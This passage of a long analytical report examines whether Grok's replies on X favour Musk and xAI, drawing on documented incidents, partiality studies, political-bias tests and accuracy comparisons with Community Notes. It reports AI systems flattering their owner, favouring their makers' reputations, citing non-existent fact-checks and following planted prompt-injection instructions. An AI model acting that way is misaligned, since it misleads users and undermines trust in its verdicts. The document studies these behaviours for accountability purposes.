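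Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", meaning that users had worded their questions to trick Grok into absurd answers, and some surely had. But according to The Daily Beast (2025), many of the questions were open-ended, and Grok seemed to praise Musk without being asked to. If it compared him with LeBron James unprompted, trick wording can't explain that comparison. And if trick questions were the whole explanation, similar wording should also have produced equally lavish praise for other people.

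The timing suggests another cause. xAI released Grok 4.1 on 17 November, after two weeks of quiet testing on real users, and at least one early reviewer found it more eager to please than earlier versions. A model that has learned to please people might well overpraise its owner, even if nobody asked it to. Musk called the answers absurd and insulted himself to make the point.

No comparable case from 2026 has become widely known. The nearest is from August 2026, when Grok made false accusations against Musk and called for an assassination. Grok then attributed this to a "prompt-injection glitch", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026). In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in text that the model reads, and the model follows them as if they came from the company. If that is what happened, outsiders caused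 Grok to make the false accusations against its owner.

### Orders, side effects and guesses about what the owner wants

An answer can come to suit the owner in three ways. Someone at the company may order it, a change made for another purpose may cause it, or the model may infer what its owner would want without being told to.

Orders, side effects and a model's guesses at its owner's wishes leave different traces. An order usually affects a narrow subject, and someone may find the instruction or connect it to an earlier complaint. A side effect tends to spread to subjects nobody had in mind, and some of the results will embarrass the owner. When a model is guessing, there is no instruction to find, and the behaviour may disappear if the question is worded so that the owner seems irrelevant.

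| Case | Best explanation | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025, ignoring sources on Musk and Trump | Order | Whether the employee acted alone |
| April 2025, no longer naming Musk | Unclear | Nobody found an instruction |
| May 2025, "white genocide" | Order | Who gave it |
| July 2025, shift to the right | Order | How closely Musk directed the wording |
| July 2025, praise of Hitler | Side effect | Whether the newer prompt contributed |
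| July 2025, greatest threat to civilisation | Order | What the company actually changed |
| July 2025, searching for Musk's posts | Inference | Whether training had encouraged it |
| August 2025, suspension of the account | Unclear | Musk's word is the only evidence for an error |
| November 2025, praise of Musk | Side effect or inference | Whether some users tricked Grok |

xAI explained most of these cases, and none of its explanations blamed Musk. It blamed employees in February and May, and old code in July. Musk blamed users in November. These explanations may all be true, but they came from people with a stake in the matter, so they deserve more weight when someone else has checked them. The account of Grok 4's searches is the most credible because Willison had examined the prompt and suggested much the same explanation four days before xAI gave it.

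A model's guesses about what its owner wants can also be partly the owner's doing. Suppose xAI's graders had rewarded answers that fitted Musk's opinions, or that he had complained about enough answers for engineers to learn what he liked. Grok might then side with him on a subject that nobody had discussed. Musk would not have ordered that answer, but he would have influenced it considerably. If the company discovers that its model defers to the owner and leaves it that way, the deference becomes the company's choice. In July 2025 xAI chose to correct Grok's deference to Musk.

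It makes no difference to Ana whether a false verdict on her post came from an order or an accident, but the distinction matters for predicting the next false verdict. An order can favour Musk on the exact subject he cares about and leave other answers unchanged, whereas a side effect is as likely to hurt him as to help him. The Hitler episode, for example, hurt him.

### How much goes unseen

Musk has changed Grok's answers. His promise about the "idiotic" answer and his hours of work on the system prompt leave little room for doubt, and his own posts contradict the defense that he doesn't interfere.

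How often Musk interferes is harder to say, because outsiders can count only the interventions they catch. Suppose they caught five in 2025. The true number was probably about six if they normally catch nine out of ten, but about fifty if they catch one in ten. Outsiders can't work out their detection rate from the known cases, because most of those were easy to notice. In one, Grok brought up South Africa in answers about baseball, and in another it printed an instruction with Musk's name in it. A slight bias toward Tesla in Grok's answers would not have attracted the same attention.

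All confirmed interventions concerned Musk's reputation or politics. None concerned Starlink's prices, the safety of Tesla's cars or the lawsuits against SpaceX. The lack of known cases on those subjects is only mildly reassuring. The company may leave them alone, but they are also where a small change would be hardest to spot and worth the most money.

The most conspicuous incidents lasted about two weeks in total, at most, or 4% of the year. These were the February instruction, the "white genocide" replies, the praise of Hitler and the searches for Musk's posts. Even during those weeks, most questions had nothing to do with the subjects affected. Judged by these incidents alone, Ana's 20% chance of interference would look far too high for an ordinary dispute. The slower changes are the bigger worry, because nobody knows how long Grok's reluctance to name Musk as a source of misinformation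 lasted, and the instruction to distrust the media could have influenced any answer that depended on news reports.

The company's internal records could answer most of these questions. Its published prompts cover only part of what shapes an answer, so investigators would need a log for each stage:

- For the system prompt, every version that the @grok account actually used, with the time of each change, the person who made it, the person who approved it and the reason.
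- For training, the instructions to graders and the lists of removed or favoured sources, with any entries that mention Musk, his companies or their rivals.
- For retrieval, the results that Grok read before each reply, and any rule that moved a source up or down.
- For published answers, a copy of every reply that the company deleted, along with the reason and the name of whoever asked for it.

With these logs, investigators could work out what happened in April 2025. If a new instruction or a blocked source appeared just before Grok stopped naming Musk, The Decoder was right to suspect a deliberate change. If nothing changed except the articles Grok was reading, it was probably wrong. Investigators could also compare how many edits followed complaints from Musk with how many followed complaints from ordinary users. They would also need records of his requests to staff, including any that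 employees refused. An order he gave by phone would not appear in these logs, although the resulting edit should.

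## Whether the answers favour the owner: statistical tests

The interventions of 2025 came to light because somebody noticed a strange answer. A small, consistent bias towards xAI would show up only in a comparison of many answers. Finke and Casper made such a comparison in 2026 with 21 models, including three versions of Grok. The Grok models were more lenient towards xAI than towards other companies, and they favoured their maker more than any other company's models favoured theirs.

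### How Finke and Casper ran the test

Finke and Casper looked for embarrassing news about seven AI companies: xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Most of the stories came from two years of the *New York Times* and of Hacker News, a site where programmers share links. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, scored each story for how damaging and how controversial it was, and they kept the worst ones about each company. They added some stories suggested by experts on AI policy and journalism. They also added 15 about DeepSeek and Alibaba, because their search had found few about those two companies. The final set had 206 stories.

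The researchers registered their hypotheses and methods before questioning the models, so they couldn't pick whichever analysis gave the most striking result. They then gave the models the stories, each with one of 25 questions. Some questions asked for a summary, or for anything the article left out. Others asked whether the story was a reason to boycott the company or replace its leadership. Two were close to what Ben asks Grok. In these, the user suspects that a story is right, or that it is wrong, and asks whether it is accurate.

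AI models from all seven companies graded the answers without being told which model had written them. Each answer got marks from 1 to 5 for language, content and completeness, and Finke and Casper averaged the three. A high score meant the answer was favourable to the company in the story.

### Partiality as a difference of differences

A kind answer about xAI doesn't prove partiality. Grok might be kind to every company, or the story might be a mild one. These invented scores show how to allow for both:

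| | Stories about xAI | Stories about other companies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 3.0 | 2.8 | +0.2 |
| Other companies' models | 2.2 | 2.6 | −0.4 |

Grok scores 0.2 higher on xAI's stories than on the rest. The other models score 0.4 lower on xAI's stories, which suggests that those stories really are worse. Grok's partiality is the difference between these two gaps, 0.2 − (−0.4) = 0.6. Dividing by 4, the distance between the lowest and highest marks, gives 0.15. If Grok had averaged 2.4 on xAI's stories, its gap would have matched the other models' and its partiality would have been zero.

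The real analysis had to make this comparison across all the models, stories, judges and questions at once. Finke and Casper therefore fitted an equation to the scores:

score = μ + αᵢ + βⱼ + γₖ + νₜ + θ × χ + error

- μ is the average score.
- αᵢ is how kind a particular model is to every company.
- βⱼ is how kindly models in general treat a particular story.
- γₖ and νₜ allow for lenient judges and for questions that invite kind answers.
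- χ is +½ if the story is about the company that made the model, and −½ if it is about another company.
- θ is the partiality, the extra kindness left over when a model discusses its own maker.

They estimated θ separately for each company. To see whether chance could explain the results, they shuffled the unexplained part of the scores a million times, estimating θ again after each shuffle. For xAI, DeepSeek and Anthropic, no shuffle produced an estimate as large as the original.

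| Company | Partiality (θ) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

Finke and Casper concluded that models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI are partial to their makers. They found no evidence of this partiality in models from Alibaba, Meta or Google.

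A partiality of 1 would mean that a model's answers were as favourable as possible to its own company and as unfavourable as possible to all the others. No usable chatbot would behave like that, so 0.148 is larger than it looks. It amounts to about 0.6 of a point on the five-point scale.

The most flattering answer Finke and Casper found from Grok 4.3 concerned an episode from July 2025, when Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinions before giving its own. A user shared a blog post about the episode and asked whether to change anything in their dealings with xAI. Grok advised against it, calling the episode "a transient reasoning quirk that xAI detected, publicly acknowledged, and fixed". xAI did acknowledge the behaviour, but only after users had spotted it and written about it. Finke and Casper picked this answer because it was extreme, so it isn't typical.

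How much Ana should worry depends on whether the kinder answers are also wrong. The scores don't show this, because an answer can score highly by softening its language while getting the facts right. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an even-handed Grok would misjudge 10% of true accusations against xAI and 10% of false ones, while a Grok that leans towards the company wrongly clears it of 15% of true accusations and wrongly upholds only 5% of false ones. If Ana starts at 50%, a verdict of "false" from the leaning Grok should leave her about 86% confident that the accusation is false (0.95 divided by 1.10), instead of 90%. A verdict of "true" should leave her about 94% confident that it is true. A lean of this size lowers her confidence in a "false" verdict much less than a 20% chance of outright interference, which lowered it to 77%.

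### Other explanations for xAI's score

Because the measure is relative, it would also be positive if Grok treated xAI fairly and every other company's models were too hard on xAI. This is plausible because the xAI stories in Finke and Casper's search were the most controversial of any company's, averaging 6.8 out of 10 against 3.9 for OpenAI's, and some of that controversy is presumably about Musk's politics. A model whose politics were closer to his would discuss those stories more favourably, whoever had built it. The equation can't remove this effect, because it adjusts for each story by the same amount for every model.

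The AI judges are a less likely cause. Finke and Casper found no sign that judges favoured answers that were kind to the judges' own makers. They also considered that a model may doubt a story that broke after the model's training ended. Anthropic's models doubted far more of the stories about Anthropic than of the other stories, according to a keyword search of their answers. But when Finke and Casper adjusted for the dates, the estimate for xAI stayed at 0.148.

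The confidence intervals are probably too narrow for generalising to new stories. The shuffling treats every answer as independent evidence, but three Grok models are likely to give similar answers about the same article. Still, xAI's estimate is far enough from zero that somewhat wider intervals wouldn't change the conclusion.

Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. At least 23 answers, all from two Claude models, mentioned that the question might be a test. None of Grok's answers did, but a model can detect a test without mentioning it.

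The bigger difference between this study and Ben's thread is that Finke and Casper reached the models through the developer interface and supplied the article themselves. Grok didn't have to search the web or X, and it ran without the @grok account's system prompt. The experiment therefore left out two of the stages where the company can most easily shape a reply. It also covered only news about AI companies, so it doesn't show how Grok handles questions about Tesla's doors or Starlink's prices.

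Promptfoo, which makes software for testing AI models, asked about Musk's companies more widely in *Evaluating political bias in LLMs* and got the opposite result. Grok 4 was harsher on them than any of the other models. But Promptfoo also found Grok 4 the most contrarian of the group and the most inclined to take extreme positions, so it might be harsh on every company. In the invented table, Grok could score below the other models in both columns and still have a partiality of 0.15. Promptfoo's result is therefore some evidence against a strong bias in Musk's favour in the summer of 2025, but it doesn't contradict Finke and Casper as directly as it seems to.

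### Newer models look less partial

Finke and Casper found that the newest model was the least partial at each of the four companies with partial models. They had not originally planned this analysis, and most of the differences are tiny. GPT-5.5 scored 0.031 and the much older GPT-4o scored 0.032. Grok 4.3 tied with Grok Build, another xAI model, at 0.130.

The drop in score from Grok 4.20 to Grok 4.3 is more convincing. Grok 4.20 scored 0.183, the highest of all 21 models, and its confidence interval doesn't overlap with Grok 4.3's. xAI may have made its models fairer, or the newer model may be better at recognising a test.

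Grok 4.20 is also one of the two models used in the Community Writer, the company's system for drafting Community Notes. A model that plays down bad news about xAI when discussing an article might well leave a false defence of the company uncorrected, although drafting a short note with sources is a different task.

### Three possible causes

Finke and Casper's experiment doesn't explain why some models are partial, but they suggest three causes, which resemble the orders, side effects and guesses behind the incidents of 2025.

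A company may deliberately bias a model in its own favour, by training or instructing it to protect the company's reputation. Finke and Casper point to a passage in the document Anthropic uses to shape Claude's character, where Anthropic asks Claude to be careful about causing the company legal or reputational harm. In the same document, Anthropic tells Claude not to privilege the company's interests when helping users, so the passage is weak evidence of intent.

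A model may also come to favour its owner by accident. If a company trains a model on its employees' writing, for example, it is training it on a lot of text by people who like the company. Grok is an unusual case because its training data includes posts from X, where Musk and his admirers are very active. Nobody has shown that those posts caused Grok's lean towards its owner.

Or a model may arrive at the behaviour by itself, since it can identify its maker, and protecting its maker's reputation could help it reach other goals. This is the most speculative of the three, though Grok 4's searches for Musk's posts make it a little more plausible for xAI's models.

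### Chatbots that favour whatever they are told they are

Experiments in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) support the idea that a model's knowledge of its maker affects its answers. The experiments tested versions of GPT, Gemini, Claude, Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral, but not Grok. In the main task, a model received two names, such as GPT and Gemini, and a list of good and bad words, and had to write one of the names beside each word.

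On ChatGPT's website, GPT-4o answered in GPT's favour 98% of the time when the other name was Gemini. Through the developer interface the figure was 53%, which is no better than chance. The researchers suspected that the model didn't know its own name there, so they added a line telling it that it was ChatGPT. The figure rose to 94%. When they told it instead that it was Gemini, the figure fell to 0.2%.

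The preference extended to companies. GPT-4o favoured OpenAI over Google 98% of the time when told it was ChatGPT, and 10% of the time when told it was Gemini. The effect was weaker for chief executives. GPT-4o favoured Google's Sundar Pichai over OpenAI's Sam Altman under either name, but by less when told it was ChatGPT.

Because pairing words is very different from settling a dispute, Lehr and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and Gemini to rate job candidates and software. The models gave higher marks to the candidate who praised them, or to the product built on them, in 20 of 24 comparisons. The differences were often less than a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. Telling the models to be neutral had almost no effect.

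If Grok works the same way, tests through the developer interface could understate how much @grok favours xAI. Finke and Casper point out that almost all commercial chatbots have a system prompt that gives them their name, and on X every user who tags Grok supplies the name again. To find out why the Grok models favoured xAI, researchers could repeat Finke and Casper's questions after telling Grok that it is Claude. If the bias disappeared, it would have depended on Grok's identity. If it remained, Grok's politics or its training data would be a better explanation.

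*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) used questions that ordinary users might ask. In one, a user considering investing in an AI company asks how likely the AI bubble is to burst within five years. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini was slightly less favourable when the company was Google. Some of the questions named xAI, but the paper reports no results for Grok. The researchers developed most of their tests on Claude, which could make Claude look worse than the others.

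Another of their tests shows how a model can mislead without writing anything false. A user asks for research to help decide whether to leave an interesting job for a duller, better-paid one. One well-known paper argues that employees can make a dull job more meaningful by reshaping it. Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50% of its answers when Anthropic was offering the duller job, but in 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. The paper is real, so a user who looked it up would find nothing wrong. Grok could favour Starlink in the same way, by citing the official price page more often than customers' complaints.

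Fable 5 mentioned a possible conflict of interest in just over half of its answers about offers from Anthropic. Finke and Casper found that some of Claude's answers about Anthropic also disclosed that Anthropic made Claude, while none of the Grok models disclosed who made them.

These studies' results differ for some companies. GPT was slightly partial in Finke and Casper's test and mostly neutral in the tests by Betley and colleagues. Gemini strongly preferred itself in the word task, yet Google's models showed no favour towards Google when they discussed news or investments. The studies used different versions of the models, which may explain some of the differences. But the results for Google suggest that a company can build a capable chatbot that isn't partial to it, and that xAI's score therefore wasn't inevitable.

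### Studies of Grok's politics point in different directions

Most public argument about slanted chatbots concerns political parties. Vice President JD Vance has said that the people who build AI will push their politics into every answer. Molloy (2026), in *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well*, mocks him for apparently exempting Musk, the one man who has been caught doing it.

Four tests of Grok reached results that look impossible to reconcile:

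| Test | Version of Grok | Task | Result for Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford-led study | Released by late summer 2025 | Answer political questions, which Americans then rate | The most left-wing model |
| Promptfoo | Grok 4 | Respond on a seven-point scale | Left of centre, close to neutral |
| *Washington Post* | Tested in June 2026 | Answer researchers' questions about divisive issues | Leaned left |
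| Convovo | Grok 4.7, October 2026 | Search the web, then name one candidate to vote for | Republican in 92% of two-party choices |

In the Stanford-led study, more than 10,000 Americans rated the slant of answers that 24 models from eight companies gave to 30 political questions, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a stronger slant than Democrats did, but Democrats also perceived one in the models of seven of the eight companies. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, written by one of the researchers, reports that people judged Grok the most left-wing of all.

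An answer that seems left-leaning can still be correct. Someone who thinks the 2020 election was stolen may see a correct answer about it as biased. The Democrats' ratings make it harder to dismiss the whole result this way, because Democrats had less reason to be annoyed by a left-leaning answer.

The *Washington Post* looked at which side's arguments chatbots presented. *AI politically biased*, Jewish World Review's reprint of the article, reports that ChatGPT's model gave only left-leaning arguments on nearly every question, while Gemini mostly presented both sides. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* reports that every chatbot tested, including Grok, leaned left.

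### Forcing a choice between candidates

Four months later the research group Convovo, working with Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, got a very different result. *AI也有政黨傾向？*, by the Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026), describes the method and recalculates the main figures from Convovo's published data. Convovo used the developer interface on 21 October 2026 to ask Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 races for Congress and governor. It told the models to give one name and not to hedge. Both models could search the web, and Convovo asked each of them every question three times.

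Grok named the Republican in 952 of the 1,038 answers in which it chose between the two main parties, or 92%. GPT named the Democrat in 1,082 of 1,111, or 97%. These percentages leave out refusals. Across all 1,437 answers from each model, Grok chose a Republican in 66% and declined in 26%, while GPT chose a Democrat in 75% and declined in 22%.

A forced choice shows the direction of a lean but not its strength. A model that rates every Republican candidate 51 out of 100 and every Democrat 49 would name the Republican in every race, and so would a model that rates them 90 and 10. If Convovo had asked for ratings, the first model would have looked almost neutral. Grok's 92% could therefore reflect a fairly small but consistent lean.

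Grok's choices also seem to have depended on web search. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Grok declined in 27 of 30 races without web access, a figure that probably comes from a small pilot. In a full run, Convovo switched off search and listed the candidates' names and parties. Grok then refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, and GPT in 43. Because Convovo made both changes at once, the list may have contributed to the refusals.

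The two models also differed in how they searched and which sources they used, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026). Begeek adds that Grok relied partly on conservative sources. Those sources may have led Grok to choose Republicans, but a political lean in the model could also have led it to those sources, because Grok selects its own search terms and which results to use.

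Convovo also found that each request to Grok contained about 1,240 more tokens (words or pieces of words) than the researchers had written, and they could neither read nor remove the extra text. Begeek describes it as additional instructions. It might only be directions for using the search tool, but it means that researchers who use the developer interface can't assume they are testing Grok without company instructions. If the older Grok models received similar text, some of the partiality that Finke and Casper measured could have come from a prompt instead of from training.

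### How all four results can be true

The tests used different versions of Grok, and the company can change Grok's politics quickly. In the *New York Times* analysis, edits to the system prompt were enough to move many of its answers within weeks. A year before Convovo's test, a writer at the conservative site PJ Media (2025) showed Grok a picture of a ballot with California's Proposition 50, a Democratic-backed plan for new congressional districts. Grok recommended voting yes. This is only one conversation, but it shows that Grok hasn't always given Republican voting advice.

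The questions also differed. A model can give left-leaning answers about health care or abortion and still recommend Republican candidates if its search brings up articles that favour them.

The interface may matter most for Ben. Convovo found that the ChatGPT and Grok chat apps refused to answer the question that both models answered through the developer interface. According to 林's article, OpenAI also said that such tests don't represent the experience of using ChatGPT. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) provides good evidence for this claim. In the last days before the midterm elections, 160 Americans put the same questions to ChatGPT from their own accounts. Only 2 of its 576 answers to requests for voting advice recommended a candidate outright.

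When ChatGPT could draw on a user's earlier conversations, though, those answers moved slightly towards that user's party, mainly through what they emphasised. If @grok adapts to the person who tags it, Ana and Ben could get different verdicts on the same post. None of the tests of Grok's politics examined its public replies on X, so they don't show whether this happens.

### Favouring a party and favouring an owner

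Musk supports Republicans, so a Republican lean and a lean towards Musk often predict the same verdict, but they still need separate tests. If a Republican senator accused Starlink of overcharging rural customers, a chatbot that favoured Republicans would tend to side with the senator, and one that favoured Musk with Starlink. Musk's public quarrel with Trump in June 2025 produced many real disputes of this kind.

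There is already some evidence that a chatbot can favour its owner without sharing the owner's politics. The *Post* found Grok leaning left in June 2026, weeks after the period covered by Finke and Casper's stories. If the *Post* tested a similar model, Grok was giving left-leaning answers about policy while playing down bad news about xAI. That would weaken the suggestion that Grok favours xAI because it shares Musk's politics. Critics then couldn't infer a bias towards Musk from Grok's choice of Republicans in October, nor could defenders rule one out from its left-leaning answers.

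### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares @grok's public replies in disputes that involve Musk's interests with its replies in similar disputes that don't. Such a comparison would test the arrangement on X far more directly than questions sent through the developer interface. It could use the same difference of differences:

1. Collect fact-checking requests about Musk and his companies, and match each with a request about someone else. A claim about a Tesla's doors might go with a claim about another carmaker's doors.
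2. Put the same requests to a chatbot whose owner has no stake in them, such as Perplexity's.
3. Count how often each chatbot's verdict favours the company or person under attack.
4. Subtract the other chatbot's gap between the two kinds of dispute from Grok's gap.

The second chatbot is there because the matching will never be perfect. Tesla may attract more false accusations than other carmakers, and its admirers may word their questions differently. Both chatbots would receive the same accusations in the same words, so comparing their answers would cancel out most of these differences.

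To have an 80% chance of detecting a lean of 10 percentage points, researchers would need about 780 disputes of each kind if the two chatbots' verdicts were unrelated, and fewer if they usually agreed. Researchers could find that many. If only 1% of the 447,083 requests that Renault and colleagues found in 2025 involved Musk or his companies, that would be almost 4,500 requests.

Old replies would show only how Grok behaved in 2025, so a study of the current model would have to collect new ones. Researchers would need to save each reply soon after it appeared and check later whether it was still there. If X had deleted the answers that embarrassed Musk, the surviving replies would make Grok look more biased in his favour than it was. The deletions would themselves be evidence of the owner's influence.

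## How accurate and how fast the verdicts are, compared with Community Notes and fact-checkers

When a dispute doesn't involve Musk, Ben mainly wants to know how often Grok is right and whether a better verdict would arrive in time.

### Agreement with professional fact-checkers

For *Fact-checking using AI* (latest version September 2026), Renault and colleagues hired three professional fact-checkers to rate 188 X posts as true, false or uncertain. Grok and Perplexity's bot had both already answered these posts. Grok 3's verdicts matched a fact-checker's rating 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers matched each other 59.3% of the time. *Fact-check?*, by Wack and Warren, gives the paper's main results.

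A score of 57.9% looks poor, but even a perfect chatbot could not have come close to 100%. When two fact-checkers disagree about a post, no verdict can match both of them. To see how low the ceiling might be, suppose each fact-checker picks the right label with probability p, and otherwise picks either wrong label with equal probability. Two fact-checkers then agree with this probability:

p² + (1 − p)² / 2

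Setting this to 0.593 gives a p of about 0.75. A chatbot that was always right would therefore agree with a fact-checker only 75% of the time, because the fact-checker would be wrong the other 25%. On the same assumptions, Grok's 57.9% agreement rate means it was right about 73% of the time, slightly less often than the fact-checkers.

Real fact-checkers don't make mistakes at random like this. One might call an exaggerated statistic false and another call it uncertain, and neither would be clearly wrong. They may also share some errors. In that case, a perfect chatbot would score even lower than 75%, and a chatbot that made the same errors would score higher than its true accuracy.

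Grok compared less well with fact-checkers in an earlier version of the paper. On 100 posts, Grok matched a fact-checker 54.5% of the time, while the fact-checkers matched each other 64.0% of the time. Renault and colleagues found this gap statistically significant. By the same arithmetic, Grok would be right about 65% of the time and a fact-checker 79%. The newer sample of 188 posts deserves more weight because it is larger, but its margin of error is still roughly 7 percentage points either way. Grok 3 may have been about as reliable as one professional fact-checker working alone, or clearly worse.

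In the earlier version, Grok also agreed with the fact-checkers more often when the researchers reached it through the developer interface. Its agreement with them there did not differ significantly from their agreement with each other. The public bot may have done worse because it ran an older model, had different instructions or searched less before answering, all of which the company chooses. Tests through the developer interface may therefore overstate the accuracy of the account that answers Ben.

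A model's accuracy at fact-checking seems to depend heavily on what it reads before answering. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* tested how well 15 models could predict PolitiFact's ratings of more than 6,000 claims. The models struggled, perhaps partly because they had to choose among six labels, some of them similar, but they did better when the researchers gave them selected evidence. Grok was not tested, but if it works the same way, better retrieval might improve its verdicts more than a better model would.

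### What users ask, and how Grok answers

Only a minority of Grok's replies are verdicts. Bobek and colleagues used an AI model to sort by purpose a random sample of 169,137 exchanges from 7 March to 28 May 2025. The largest group, 36.6%, asked for general information, such as who was in a picture. Another 17.8% asked Grok to verify something, 12.5% wanted a debate and 9.9% wanted a joke. The verification share is more than twice the 7.6% that Renault and colleagues reported, probably because the teams defined such requests differently and Bobek and colleagues included every language. Just over half of the requests in their sample were not in English. Most users (77%) tagged Grok only once.

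Wack and Warren looked only at verification. They took a 10% random sample of replies on X from January and February 2026 that tagged Grok and contained a phrase such as "is this true" or "fact-check this", which gave them 47,899 requests. They dropped requests about deleted posts and about replies, which Community Notes rarely covers, leaving 29,294 posts. Claude sorted Grok's answers into the four verdicts.

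Among all posts with an answer, Grok rated 40.0% true, 37.9% false and 20.0% mixed, and declined to judge 2.1%. Of the 19,042 posts on which it gave a clear verdict, it rated 51.4% true. A refusal rate of 2.1% would be remarkably low for a service that people use during breaking news, but it is probably an underestimate. When two people sorted 100 of the replies, they counted six or seven refusals where Claude counted one.

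Claude classified about a quarter of the requests as jokes, taunts or otherwise not real questions. Leaving them out raised the share of true posts to only 53.2%.

Professional fact-checkers publish a very different mix of verdicts. Wack and Warren analysed about 118,000 English-language claims that 39 organisations checked between 1995 and 2025, and found that the organisations rated only 8% of them true. Fact-checkers mostly choose to check claims they suspect are false. One exception, Wisconsin Watch, answers readers' questions, and it rated 74% of its claims true. If Ana's post about Starlink is accurate, Grok will at least answer a question about it, while a professional is unlikely to publish a fact-check confirming it and Community Notes isn't allowed to display a note confirming it.

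An even split between true and false is no evidence that the verdicts are right, since a coin would produce the same split.

### Where Grok contradicts Perplexity or a displayed note

Wack and Warren checked Grok's verdicts by giving Perplexity's search model a sample of 600 requests, 200 each from those Grok had rated "true", "false" and "mixed", without Grok's answers. Where Perplexity's model reached a clear conclusion, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones.

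Those figures are much higher than the 52.6% agreement that Renault and colleagues found between Grok's and Perplexity's public replies. But Renault and colleagues counted it as a disagreement when one bot hedged and the other gave a clear answer, while Wack and Warren asked only about the post's central claim and left out posts that Perplexity couldn't resolve. The results look much more alike if only clear verdicts count. Renault and colleagues found that one bot called a post true and the other called it false 13.6% of the time. Those contradictions make up at least about a fifth of the posts on which both bots were clear, because some of the agreements may have been on hedged answers. In Wack and Warren's sample the figure was 18%.

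When two bots contradict each other about a claim, one of them is wrong, so a contradiction rate of 18% means their average error rate on such posts is at least 9%. The real rate is probably higher, because both can make the same mistake, especially if they rely on the same articles. Perplexity also couldn't see the pictures and videos in the posts, so the check is weakest on faked images.

About 800 of the posts in the sample had both a displayed Community Note and a clear verdict from Grok. Grok's verdict was "false" for roughly 81% of them, in line with the note. On the other 152 posts, its verdict appeared to contradict the note. Claude read the notes on those posts and found that 57% rejected the central claim outright, while 37% objected to something else, such as missing context or a fact that had since changed. One note stated that "the core story is true". So Grok and the displayed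 notes contradicted each other less often than the raw figures suggest.

This result is moderately favorable to Grok, but it covers only posts that raters from both sides considered misleading, so it can't measure how often Grok wrongly rejects accurate posts.

Grok's verdicts on the same post also sometimes conflict. In the same sample, Wack and Warren found 233 posts that were rated true in one reply and false in another. At most 4,530 posts received more than one clear verdict, so at least 5% of those posts got contradictory ones. A user who dislikes an answer can therefore sometimes get a different one by asking again.

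### One minute for a reply, seven hours for a note

In early 2026 Grok's median reply came 59 seconds after the request. The median displayed Community Note appeared 7.3 hours after the first request to Grok about the same post. Only 55 of the 968 posts with a displayed note had one before anybody asked Grok.

Writing the notes seems to account for little of the delay in Community Notes. On posts that received any note, contributors wrote the first one a median of half an hour after the first request. Most of the delay probably comes from waiting for enough raters from both sides to approve the note, and this approval is also the system's main protection against error.

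Grok replies quickly, but only after someone asks. Bobek and colleagues found that in the spring of 2025, users asked for verification a median of six hours after a post appeared, while the first displayed note arrived after a median of 21 hours. Many people will have read a popular post before either appears. Still, users had called on Grok first on 86% of the posts that eventually got a displayed note. If Grok wrongly clears Tesla, its answer may be the only one in the thread for most of a day.

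The difference in coverage is larger than the difference in speed. Of the posts that users asked Grok about in early 2026, 15.6% received at least one proposed Community Note and 3.3% had one displayed. Wack and Warren found Grok's answers to 83% of the requests and may have missed some. Non-paying users could still tag Grok during those two months, so fewer disputes may get an answer now.

Notes go disproportionately to popular posts. Among the most-liked fifth of the posts, 34% had a proposed note, but only 6.2% had a displayed one. In the least-liked fifth, the figures were 1.2% and 0.1%.

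A displayed note reaches more people than a Grok reply, because everyone who sees the post can see the note. Grok's replies are easy to miss. In the study by Bobek and colleagues, the median reply had 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies. Those 44 views are about twice the figure from Mei and colleagues, but far fewer than a popular post gets. Most readers of Ana's post would not see the reply Ben requested.

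### Answers that name no source

In Wack and Warren's sample, 30.4% of the answers named a source or included a link, 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% gave a verdict with no evidence.

For Ben, the missing sources are a bigger problem than an error rate of one in ten or even one in four. If Grok links to Starlink's price page, he can open it and see whether the verdict follows. If Grok only writes that "reports confirm" the price, he has to trust it or research the price himself. The missing sources also weaken the claim that public replies expose a slant, because usually nobody outside the company can tell what a reply was based on.

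Grok sometimes cites evidence that doesn't exist. In the MSNBC case of October 2025, it cited "multiple fact-checks" as showing that the protest video dated from 2017. According to That's Nonsense, there were no such fact-checks. There was only a proposed Community Note, which was also wrong and offered no evidence. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) reports that X never displayed that note, although screenshots of it spread. Grok gave the right date two days later.

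In this case, the bridging algorithm correctly withheld a false note that hadn't received enough support from raters. Ordinary users would never have seen the note if others hadn't copied it. Grok repeated it publicly before the raters had reached a verdict. Agreement between Grok and Community Notes therefore isn't always independent confirmation, because one may have copied the other.

### Fake and recycled footage in wartime

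Grok has done especially badly with videos of breaking news. The best-documented example comes from *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), by DFRLab, a research group that investigates disinformation. DFRLab collected Grok's posts in English, Arabic and Spanish from 12 to 15 June 2025 and identified nearly 130,000 about the war. Almost half of these dealt with misinformation or verification. The total reflects what people asked about. DFRLab did not check all the posts for accuracy, and its evidence of errors comes from a few cases it examined closely.

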